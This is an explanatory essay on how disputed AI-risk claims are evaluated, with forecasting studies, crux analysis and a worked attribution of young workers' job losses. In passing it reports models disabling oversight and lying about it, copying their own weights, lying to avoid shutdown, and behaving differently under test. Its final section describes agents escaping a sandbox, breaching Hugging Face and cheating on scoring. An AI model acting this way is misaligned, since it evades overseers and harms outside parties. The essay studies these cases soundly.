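# Disputed claims about AI risk: how they are evaluated, funded and acted on

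## What a disputed risk claim is, and who judges it

A disputed claim about AI risk is a statement, on which informed people disagree, that artificial intelligence has caused or could cause harm. Some of these claims concern the present, such as the claim that AI is taking jobs from young workers. Others concern the future, including the claim that AI could cause human extinction. Governments, companies and research funders have to decide whether to act on many such claims before the experts agree. Most of the argument is about general-purpose AI, which includes systems, such as the models behind ChatGPT, that can perform many kinds of task. The sharpest disputes concern frontier AI, the most capable of these systems at a given time.

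### Cause and size

A risk attribution is a claim that a given cause produced a harm, or that it accounts for a given amount or share of a risk. The two kinds of claim need different evidence, but people often switch from one to the other.

The claim that AI has reduced employment among young people is a claim about cause. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a 40-member body set up by the UN General Assembly, reported a relative fall in employment of roughly 15% among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. Economists using Danish data found almost no effect. The panel took the contrast as evidence that the same technology can have different results under different institutions. This interpretation may be right, but it assumes that AI caused the American fall. If a general slowdown in American hiring hit the same occupations, the two countries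 would differ even if AI had no effect in either.

"AI accounts for a quarter of the attacks on hospital computers" is a claim about the size of a risk. In an invented example, criminals would carry out 100 successful attacks a year without AI and 130 with it. AI then adds 30 attacks, which is a 30% increase and 23% of the new total. Both percentages are correct, but two people who each quote a different one may think they disagree.

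Both senses depend on a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the supposed cause. In the example, the counterfactual is 100 attacks, a number nobody can observe once criminals have AI. The 30 extra attacks are the marginal risk, which is the risk AI adds to what people could already do without it. The size of the marginal risk depends on where the comparison starts. If the models already on the market had raised the number of attacks to 128, the developer of a new model could truthfully say that its product adds only two, even though AI as a whole still adds 30. Many models that each seem harmless by this measure can together add a large risk.

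A probability means little without a specified event and period. A 10% chance of a disaster by 2030 is far more alarming than a 10% chance by 2100. Severity is the amount of harm the event would cause if it happened. Multiplying probability by severity gives the expected harm, which is useful for comparing risks but hides the difference between a small chance of a huge loss and the certainty of a smaller one. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths has the same expected toll as the certainty of a thousand deaths, yet few governments would treat them alike. Catastrophic risk, the chance of harm on a very large scale, is usually like the first case, with a low or unknown probability and extreme severity.

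### Four sources of disagreement

Experts may disagree about a risk because they differ on facts, causal models, definitions or values. The dispute over whether advanced AI may escape human control involves all four. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines loss of control as a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. According to the report, experts disagree on whether outcomes as severe as human extinction are plausible.

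Experts may disagree about the facts. In one set of experiments, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about having done so. In another laboratory study, a model copied what it had been told were its own code and weights (the numbers that training produces) to a new server. But the models of the time could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing, and they lost track of long tasks. Experts may weigh these findings differently. They may also disagree about how fast AI is improving. Bengio and colleagues estimated that the length of task AI agents can complete doubles every seven months; the UN panel gave a range of four to seven. Starting from a task that takes a person half an hour, two years of doubling every seven months leads to tasks of about five and a half hours. Doubling every four months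 leads to 32 hours, most of a working week. Better measurement can narrow factual disputes like these.

Two people can accept all of these results and still hold different causal models, or accounts of how one thing leads to another. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for loss of control: AI systems must have sufficient capabilities, they must have a propensity to use them against human control, and people must deploy them where they have the opportunity. Suppose two experts both put the chance of sufficient capabilities at 80%. The first puts the chance of a harmful propensity, given those capabilities, at 50%, and the chance that safeguards then fail at 50%, so her overall estimate is 20%. The second trusts training and monitoring more, puts each of the last two chances at 10%, and arrives at 0.8%. The figures are invented, but a 25-fold gap like this is typical, even between people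 who agree about what AI will be able to do.

Small experiments rarely settle such a disagreement. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. The first expert thinks this shows a general way that training can teach a system the wrong goal, which will become dangerous as systems improve, while the second sees an ordinary fault that testing exposed.

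Causal models of this sort rest on broader beliefs about history. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that people's answers to the prior question of whether AI will transform society at all depend more on their views of technological change than on their knowledge of the technology. One of their examples is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who accepts that each technology grows fast and then levels off, but believes that its successors continue the overall growth. A slowdown in one method of building AI would therefore not count against his forecast, although a sceptic would take it as confirmation of their doubts. Fisher and Severini's argument is persuasive for forecasts that reach decades ahead, but less so for claims about what existing systems can do, which tests can often settle.

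Differing definitions make some disagreements look larger than they are. Bengio and colleagues reserve "loss of control" for cases where recovery is next to impossible, and they distinguish a passive form, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that human control weakens even though no system resists it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote more broadly of the risk of "losing control of one or more AI agents", and treated models that lie to avoid shutdown as relevant evidence. An expert could sensibly call the broad event likely and the narrow one very unlikely, so quoting only one of those answers would misrepresent her view.

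Experts who agree on the facts can still disagree over values, and further experiments won't settle that disagreement. Two experts might both put the chance of losing control of AI, narrowly defined, at 1% over 20 years. One would keep AI out of power grids and financial systems, believing that no benefit justifies that chance of an irreversible disaster. The other would accept the risk for the sake of faster medical research, or because delay also leads to deaths. Temperament may be another factor. Fisher and Severini report that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, has attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to disposition and mood. They also report harsher explanations. The investor Marc Andreessen has called the pessimists naive or self-interested, while the critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace techno-optimism to an authoritarian ideology.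 Even a correct account of someone's motives doesn't establish whether their claim is true.

Researchers can sometimes measure which source of disagreement matters most. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a survey of economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and superforecasters (people chosen for their accuracy on short-term forecasting questions) about AI's effect on productivity. Most of the disagreement remained when respondents assumed the same rate of AI progress. They disagreed much more about how labour markets absorb AI than about how fast AI will advance, so another study of AI capabilities would have done little to bring them together.

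### Who judges, and what each can decide

Researchers choose what to test and how, and they publish results that nobody is obliged to act on. Forecasters estimate the probability of events that nobody has yet observed. They too have no power to act, although a memorable percentage can reach more people than the study behind it. Consensus bodies, which are groups appointed to write a joint assessment of the evidence for decision-makers, decide which findings to include and how to word them. The two main international bodies, which produce the *International AI Safety Report* and the UN panel's assessments, do not recommend particular policies.

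Developers have the most immediate power because they decide what to train, what to test for, when a result is bad enough to hold a model back, and who may use it. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model to selected organisations because the model could find software flaws so well. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated a frontier safety framework, which sets out how a company plans to manage risks as its models improve. Most of these commitments are voluntary.

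Funders, including foundations, state research agencies and AI companies, decide which questions researchers are paid to answer. A question that nobody funds can stay disputed for years for lack of a study, and this influence is easy to miss. Only legislators can impose duties on everyone else. They can require tests, force disclosure, assign liability, ban a product or decline to act. In the European Union, providers of high-risk AI systems will have to report serious incidents, which should in time give researchers evidence they could not have gathered alone.

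Legislators seldom have the technical knowledge to weigh the claims, so they defer to AI experts. Fisher and Severini accept the practical case for this, since regulation needs the cooperation of the people who build the systems. But they argue that a detailed understanding of today's AI gives no one special authority on the long-term course of technology, and they want a broader definition of expert. The four sources of disagreement suggest that an engineer's view deserves more weight than a legislator's on what a model can do, but not on how much risk a society should accept.

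### Why AI is a hard case

Disputes over risk are common in medicine, aviation and climate policy. With AI, three difficulties come together.

The largest harms under discussion have no precedent. Aviation regulators can count crashes, but nobody has a record of past losses of control over AI from which to calculate a rate. The absence of disasters so far is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Even if the chance of a catastrophe were 26% a year, ten years would pass without one about one time in twenty. That calculation also assumes a constant chance, which is questionable for a technology that changes every few months. Bengio and colleagues rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory to assess these risks. The evidence is much firmer for harms that are already occurring, such as fake images and software attacks.

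Developers also hold much of the evidence. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, developers largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. The panel contrasts this with the independent assessment that is standard for medicines and aircraft. Outsiders who doubt a company's reassurance or warning often cannot check it.

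Evidence about AI can also go out of date quickly. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions written to be hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months, much less time than many academic studies take from design to publication. Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, but they drew on evidence published before December 2025, so their conclusion describes the models of that time. New tests can also mislead, because some models can now tell when someone is testing them and may behave differently. These problems worsen what both international assessments call the evidence dilemma, in which acting early may waste effort on a false alarm and waiting for proof may mean acting too late.

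### From the 2023 warnings to the 2026 assessments

The dispute reached heads of government in 2023. That May, Hinton left Google over his fears about AI. The same month, the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published a short statement on the danger of extinction, signed by him and many other prominent researchers. The statement concerned existential risk, the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Less than two weeks later, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, cited the warning when he proposed steps towards global governance of AI. Fisher and Severini criticise him for presenting it as the uniform view of experts, who were deeply divided.

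Governments meeting at Bletchley Park in Britain that November commissioned a scientific assessment led by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (Bengio, 2024) drew on 75 experts, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU and the UN. According to Computer Weekly's *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety*, the experts disagreed about what AI could already do and about the likelihood of mass unemployment, AI-enabled terrorism and loss of control over AI. The first full edition followed in January 2025. The second, published in February 2026, focused more narrowly on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities.

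The UN General Assembly created its own panel in 2025, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with a wider scope that includes human rights, the economy and the environment but excludes military uses. The panel released its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, days before governments met in Geneva to discuss AI governance. Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the panel with Bengio, said it included a finding only if it had broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). This rule guards against alarmism, but it can also exclude a well-founded minority view.

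Several tasks come between a warning and a decision. Someone has to split the claim into questions that evidence can answer. If the harm has already happened, investigators look for its cause; if it has not, experimenters can test whether AI adds to an existing danger. Experts estimate what tests cannot settle, and others collect and combine their estimates. A consensus body then writes down what its members can all accept, and dissenters state their objections. Funders choose which of the remaining questions to pay for. Governments and companies choose how much evidence to demand before they act, and they often make that choice before the earlier tasks are finished.

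## Splitting a disputed claim into questions that evidence can answer

The claim that AI will escape human control is untestable as it stands, because it mixes facts, causal models, definitions and values. Splitting it into separate questions lets researchers work on those that evidence can settle, and shows people who disagree which ones evidence can't settle.

### From a claim to a dated test

The analyst first writes the claim as a conclusion and lists the premises that support it, including any the speaker left unsaid. She then labels each premise as a matter of fact, definition or values. Forecasts and claims about causes count as factual, because research can provide evidence for or against them. A dispute over a definition ends when both sides agree on a wording, and a dispute over values usually needs negotiation or a vote.

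The next step is to look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change the mind of at least one side. Many hotly argued premises fail this test. A premise isn't a crux for an optimist if he can accept the pessimist's version of it and still reach his own conclusion. Each crux then needs an observation that would change people's answer to it, a date, and someone to judge whether the observation has occurred.

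Probabilities show how much a crux is worth. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a 2024 report from the Forecasting Research Institute, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. If that happens, her estimate will rise to 28%; if it doesn't, it will fall to 15.7%. Weighted by their likelihood, the two figures have to average 20%, or she should change her estimate today. The value of the question is the uncertainty she expects the answer to remove:

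H(0.20) − [0.35 × H(0.28) + 0.65 × H(0.157)], where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

The result is about 2% of H(0.20), which is Alice's present uncertainty and therefore the amount she would learn from being told the outcome. She would learn only that small fraction from the answer to this question, even though the question sounds decisive.

### An argument for loss of control and a reply

The computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun have discussed catastrophic risk in separate episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) compares their arguments.

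Yampolskiy argues that safety would have to last forever, even as AI systems improve, rewrite themselves and encounter malicious people. Nobody has kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely. Mathematical proof can't give complete certainty, especially about a program that changes itself and can store parts of its code elsewhere. Companies recover from ordinary security failures, but nobody could recover from one that kills everyone. He concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent control.

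This conclusion is weaker than it sounds, since nobody can guarantee that a bridge will stand forever either. The argument is strongest with the added premise that the yearly chance of an unrecoverable failure never comes close to zero. If that chance were 1%, for example, the chance of such a failure within a century would be 63%.

LeCun replies that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, will emerge gradually. He says breakthroughs will spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead, and defences will improve along with attacks. Personal AI assistants, for example, will block manipulative messages much as spam filters block junk mail. The strongest version of his reply is that the yearly risk shrinks as defenders learn. If the same 1% yearly risk halves every two years, the total risk over a century is only about 4%.

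The table sorts the premises. The tests in the last column are illustrations that neither man has proposed.

| Premise | Kind | What could move it |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities will arrive slowly enough for safety work to keep up | Factual (forecast) | By the end of 2028, whether testers see partial success at self-copying at least a year before full success |
| Well-behaved AI systems can contain a harmful one before the damage is permanent | Factual (causal) | By the end of 2028, whether defenders using AI regain a sealed-off test network from a stronger attacking system |
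| Countermeasures have always followed new technologies, and will again | Factual (historical) | By the end of 2027, a count of past cases in which the defence came only after an irreversible loss |
| "Control" requires a guarantee | Definitional | No observation; the two sides could agree on a maximum yearly risk |
| Extinction is unacceptable | Evaluative | Nothing needed, since both men accept it |

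The historical premise is the hardest to test fairly. Humanity has survived every technology so far, so the historical record can't show how often defences fail against a threat that leaves no survivors. The second test is more useful because the two arguments differ on recovery.

### What opponents disagree about

Koçak and colleagues applied this kind of analysis to 493 episodes of the podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026. Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, independently extracted the guests' conclusions about AI and the premises behind them, and a third, GPT-4.1, reconciled the results. The researchers found 1,943 conclusions, with a median of five premises each. For 76% of the conclusions, the guest relied on at least one unstated premise. Guests left about 40% of their values and definitions unstated, compared with less than 10% of their factual claims about the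 present.

The researchers then used the models to compare optimistic with pessimistic conclusions and to separate root disagreements from those that would disappear if a root were settled. On existential risk, about two-thirds of the root disagreements were over forecasts and causal claims. Claims about present facts were 39% of the premises but only 19% of the roots, and values were 11% of the roots. In the debate about jobs, forecasts alone accounted for nearly half of the roots. Values mattered more in the debate about AI companions, but that sample was too small to rule out chance. Only 26% of the opposing pairs in the companion debate contradicted each other, compared with 82% on existential risk, so many supposed opponents were talking about different things.

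If these shares are roughly right, more studies of what current models can do would address about a fifth of the root disagreement over existential risk. But the shares come from the guests of one technology podcast, who are an unusual group. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, which suggests the extraction was reliable, though extracting an argument is easier than identifying the root disagreement. The method may also miss some conflicts over values. The models supplied an unstated value where an argument needed one to make sense, but a guest's tolerance for risk can affect a forecast even when the argument has no such gap.

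### Concerned experts against sceptical forecasters

Rosenberg and colleagues ran an eight-week adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023 between people who disagreed about the risk of extinction from AI. In this format, each side must describe the other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change its mind. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had each put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1%. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

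The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side. Participants and researchers proposed about 250 possible cruxes. The participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them and longer ones on four.

"Existential catastrophe" meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. The sceptics' median estimate of its probability by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate contributed little to even this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited the response of governments and the public to AI that spring.

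The table gives median answers for some of the strongest cruxes, all with a deadline of 2030. Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

| Event | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
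| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.10% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster's extinction estimate reaches 5% | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |

The first event was one of the best cruxes for reducing disagreement between the groups. If it happened, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold. Yet the researchers calculated that learning whether it happened would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average. Each group's most informative question with a 2030 deadline was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Trusting informed peers is reasonable, but superforecasters who wait for other superforecasters to change their minds still haven't said what evidence would persuade any of them.

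Misunderstanding doesn't explain the persistent gap, because each side could summarise the other's best arguments well. Arithmetic explains some of it, since a person who puts a risk at 0.1% can't coherently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of later putting it above 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, adds that if a single question could be expected to remove most of the disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already. An exception is when two people agree on what an event would mean and differ only on whether it will happen, because the event itself would then bring them together. The table shows no such case. Even if AI learned to copy itself and evade shutdown, the concerned group would still estimate the risk at 25 times the sceptics' figure.

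A larger part of the gap concerned timing. Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would surpass people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. The groups gave similar chances of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. Severe harm included extinction, the loss of half the population or very low well-being. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight and started from the fact that many species died out after humans arrived.

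The study recruited only 22 people and chose them because they disagreed strongly, so it doesn't show how experts in general respond to debate. Researchers in other fields also resist changing their minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in such projects. About 34% reported a change of belief, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated.

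### "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology"

Two widely read accounts of AI's future appeared in April 2025. In "AI 2027", Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors described AI systems that take over AI research and soon far exceed human abilities. In "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI would change society gradually, as electricity did. At a workshop that July, participants, including authors from both sides, looked for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none.

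*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay published in Asterisk in November 2025, lists 11 points of agreement. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, faster and more cheaply. Both sides expect AI to spread gradually as a normal technology until such systems exist, but agree that the result will not be normal if companies develop and deploy them within the next decade. They also agree that alignment remains unsolved, that current AI must not control critical systems, and that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous.

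They still disagree about what limits progress. Kokotajlo and his co-authors expect automated AI research to accelerate progress rapidly, and their median dates for strong AGI range from 2030 to 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor think systems will need long real-world experience that better design can't replace, and they expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. On safety, Kokotajlo's group thinks other controls will fail against increasingly superhuman systems unless researchers solve alignment first, while Narayanan and Kapoor place more trust in those controls.

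Some of the agreement follows from the definitions, because a system that can do nearly everything people do, but faster and more cheaply, could hardly have ordinary effects. The agreement on policy is more substantial, because it doesn't depend on which forecast is right.

### How cruxes fail

Some good cruxes resolve too late for governments to wait for the answer. In the 2023 study, for example, the most informative question for the concerned group was whether economic growth would exceed 15% in some year before 2070. It was nearly four times as informative as the group's best question for 2030.

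People can also use the same term to mean different things. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that when participants imagine AI resisting shutdown, a concerned one may picture a system defying governments, while a sceptic may picture a harmless incident that technically meets the wording. Definitions caused similar trouble in a dispute over the normal-technology essay, in which Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events. Scott Alexander, a co-author of "AI 2027", replied that evolution had not pushed human forecasting to its limit. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that they meant people equipped with tools and training, whose abilities are not fixed by biology. Their prediction also has no deadline, so its critics can never say that time has run out.

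Other predictions fit both accounts, so their outcomes would not show which is right. In the joint essay, both sides agreed that AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks (standard tests of ability) by 2027 or 2028, and might still fail at booking a flight in 2029. Kokotajlo's side could cite the first outcome as a sign of approaching AGI, and Narayanan and Kapoor could cite the second as evidence of the gap between tests and useful work.

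Opponents can also name different cruxes. Alexander's is whether AI will improve itself in a rapid cycle. Narayanan and Kapoor barely discussed this, because they expect outside obstacles to limit even a self-improving system. When opponents agree on a test, it may address a point that neither side considers central. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a study from an adversarial collaboration on theories of consciousness, describes how this can happen when researchers look for experiments on which every theory makes a prediction. A theory may also need extra assumptions to make any prediction, and its supporters can blame those assumptions if the prediction fails.

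According to a comment in an online discussion, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan has said that he would significantly change his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. This would be a good crux if both sides first agreed on which tasks to include and how many failures to allow. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) favour testing AI in real settings, for example by having an agent build an app and publish it in Apple's App Store. None of the paper's 18 authors co-wrote "AI 2027", so the two sides have yet to agree on this approach as a common test.

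### Are existential-risk claims unfalsifiable?

Some critics say that no observation could count against a prediction of AI catastrophe, because its believers can always reply that the dangerous system hasn't arrived yet. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) separates observable risks such as job losses, which he says are falsifiable, from speculative ones such as misaligned superintelligence. He argues that nobody has seen sustained self-improvement in machines, sixty years after the mathematician I. J. Good described machines that design ever better machines. He answers the objection that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence by saying that such a long absence should make people more sceptical.

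His answer undercuts the charge that the claim is unfalsifiable, because evidence counts against a claim if the claim becomes less likely when its predicted signs fail to appear. How much less likely depends on how probable those signs were by now if the theory were true. Suppose someone gives a theory of catastrophe a 20% chance of being true, and the signs would never appear if it were false. If the signs had a 90% chance of appearing by now under the theory, their absence lowers the estimate to 2.4%. If they had only a 10% chance, because self-improvement would begin only when AI is much more capable, the estimate falls only to 18.4%. El Louadi's review of the record also ends in November 2025, and such evidence goes out of date quickly. His line between observed and speculative risks is also insecure, since his main figure for job losses, 300 million jobs "at risk", is itself a forecast.

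An accepted theoretical solution to alignment would cut the median estimate of the concerned participants in the 2023 study from 25% to 2%. But they gave this only a 5% chance of happening by 2030, and more likely good news would lower their estimate much less. If testers found no ability to self-copy and evade shutdown by then, the median would still be about 23%. Evidence could in principle show their claim to be false, but evidence from this decade will test it only weakly.

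Sceptical views can be just as hard to test. Narayanan and Kapoor write that their thesis seems almost tautological to people who share it, and that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about it. But they accept that strong AGI within the next decade would mean their view had failed or was no longer useful.

A forecaster who postpones a predicted date may be responding to evidence rather than dodging it. Between April and November 2025, "AI 2027" pushed back its median dates for strong AGI by two to four years, citing events and an improved model. It would be fair to call a forecaster's claim unfalsifiable if they kept postponing the date without ever lowering their probability of catastrophe.

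## Working out what caused a harm that has happened

People can agree on every detail of a harm and still dispute its cause. Investigators can't rerun the past without AI, so they have to use the remaining evidence to infer what would have happened.

### The steps of attribution

The investigator first establishes what happened, to whom, when and on what scale. People who skip this step can end up explaining different events. She then lists possible causes, including ordinary ones such as a recession or a change in how the harm is counted. For each cause, she asks whether the harm would have happened, and been as large, without it. She looks for evidence that fits some of these causes better than others. Finally, she states what remains unresolved, including causes that nobody has measured.

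Asking whether a harm would have happened without a particular cause can mislead when several causes were present. Suppose a firm cancels a graduate job, and either a hiring freeze or a new AI tool would have been enough to make it do so. The firm would still have cancelled the job if only the tool or only the freeze had been absent, so neither seems to have caused the loss. The opposite problem arises when a harm needs several causes together. Removing any one of them would have prevented the harm, so each can seem to be the whole explanation.

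### Young workers' jobs in the United States

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed a fixed set of American firms from January 2021 to June 2026, using records from the payroll company ADP that covered 3.5 to 5 million employees each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to language models. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the two most exposed groups therefore fell by about 19% relative to the other three.

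That 19% is a gap between two groups of young workers, not the share who lost their jobs. Total employment at that age fell by only about 2%. Employers hired fewer young people into exposed jobs but did not dismiss more from those jobs than from others.

Older workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap. A general fall in demand for software or customer service should have hurt them too, so the cause must affect beginners more than experienced staff. AI could do this by taking over routine tasks once given to beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared occupations by how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to the model, but there was no similar pattern where they mostly use it to help with their own work. The AI explanation predicts this difference, unlike most of the alternatives.

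The economists found weak support for some other possible causes. Interest rates rose in 2022, but after adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to them, the economists still estimated a gap of 18 percentage points between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. The gap also kept widening after rates began to fall. The end of a pandemic boom in exposed jobs would explain less than half of the fall in their relative employment, which had risen by about 13 points by mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30.

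Education is harder to rule out as a cause. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the 18-point gap shrank to 9 points. If the pandemic damaged students' education, the adjustment correctly removes a rival cause. But if AI is best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. The payroll records aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

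The size of the event is also uncertain outside ADP's clients, which tend to be larger firms. In a Census Bureau survey covering 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was about 2 points, with a margin of error that included zero. The comparable gap in the ADP records was 13 points. The two sources agreed closely on professional, information and financial services. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and say they don't estimate a causal effect of AI.

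#### The case for remote work

In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue that remote work explains more of the decline in junior hiring than AI does. A firm hires a beginner partly because she will become an experienced worker. When people work from home, senior staff need more time to supervise her and she learns more slowly, so the firm has more reason to hire someone experienced instead.

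The occupations most exposed to AI also tend to be the most exposed to remote work. The two rankings have a correlation of 0.77, where 1 means they are identical. A study that measures only AI exposure can therefore attribute the effects of remote work to AI. Lambert and Schindler examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. They compared groups of occupations within firms, and the table gives their estimates of the change in the junior share of new hires for each standard deviation increase in exposure.

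| Exposure | Estimated alone | Estimated together |
|---|---|---|
| Remote work | −1.9 percentage points | −1.6 percentage points |
| AI | −1.6 percentage points | −0.45 percentage points |

They also checked which firms had advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022. Those firms later shifted further away from junior workers than similar firms that had not. There is no equally broad record of which firms adopted AI, so they couldn't test the effect of AI in the same way.

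The joint estimates depend heavily on jobs where exposure to AI and exposure to remote work differ. Bank tellers, bookkeeping clerks and receptionists, for example, are fairly exposed to AI but seldom work from home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that in jobs of this kind, too, young people's employment grew more slowly where exposure to AI was higher, which remote work doesn't easily explain. They also applied a method close to Lambert and Schindler's to the payroll records, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires.

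Part of the conflict comes from the first step, where the two teams measured different events. Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted employed people aged 22 to 25. Lambert and Schindler measured the junior share of hiring, and identified junior jobs from titles and work histories, mostly on LinkedIn. If a firm hires as many beginners as before and a larger number of experienced people, the junior share of its hiring falls even though it has cut no junior jobs.

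#### Timing and what would separate the causes

People often mistake timing for proof of cause. ChatGPT appeared just as interest rates were rising and emergency home working was becoming permanent, so any or all of these could have contributed to a decline in junior hiring that began around then. Even the starting date is uncertain. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the economist David Deming dates the relative decline in junior hiring to early 2022, several months before ChatGPT. Lambert and Schindler, whose chart he was discussing, date the downward break to late 2022. ChatGPT can't have caused any decline before its release, but it may still have contributed to the decline that followed.

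Deming's title suggests that remote work may have made junior tasks easier to hand to AI. If so, some of the decline would have required both causes, and a joint estimate could attribute losses to remote work that would not have happened without AI.

Other comparisons give mixed evidence. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen over three years for young people both with and without degrees, and treats this as evidence that AI is probably not the cause. A general slowdown would produce that pattern, but AI could still have added to unemployment among graduates. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes a study of more than 21,000 American firms in which entry-level staff grew by 12% over two years at the companies that invested most in AI. But firms that are already expanding may also be the ones that can afford AI. Freelancers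 who find work online were mostly working remotely already, so a shift to remote work is less likely to explain changes in their earnings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of one online labour platform, where writers' monthly earnings had fallen by 5.2% four months after ChatGPT's release. This suggests that AI reduced their earnings, but the effect is small and the study isn't about beginners.

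Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the ideal data would cover all workers at frequent intervals and include their ages and occupations. To tell how much AI and remote work each reduced junior hiring, researchers would also need to know when each firm adopted AI and when it allowed or ended remote work. ADP's records can't yet supply these dates, because the firms in them are anonymous. Firms that order staff back to the office but keep using AI would be especially informative, because their junior hiring should recover if remote work is the main cause.

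The evidence so far suggests that AI is responsible for some of the shortfall among ADP's clients, but not that it caused the whole 19%. It also doesn't justify the University of Warwick's headline, *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring*. Lambert and Schindler themselves say they haven't ruled out strong effects of AI on labour markets.

### The breach of Hugging Face

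In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Because this was a single event, investigators had no groups to compare and had to reconstruct the causes from records. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives OpenAI's account. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, reports a separate investigation by two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

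#### What the agents were after

The early explanation, which Fortune (2026) reported in July, was that the agents were looking for the test's answers. Fortune also reported a Hugging Face employee's view that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things". In August OpenAI still called looking up solutions online a primary driver. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed more interested in how the test was scored. Many had already found a way to get the right answers by cheating, but believed that the scoring system would reject answers obtained that way. OpenAI describes the same belief, so the two accounts differ mainly in emphasis. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers better would not have stopped agents that already had them.

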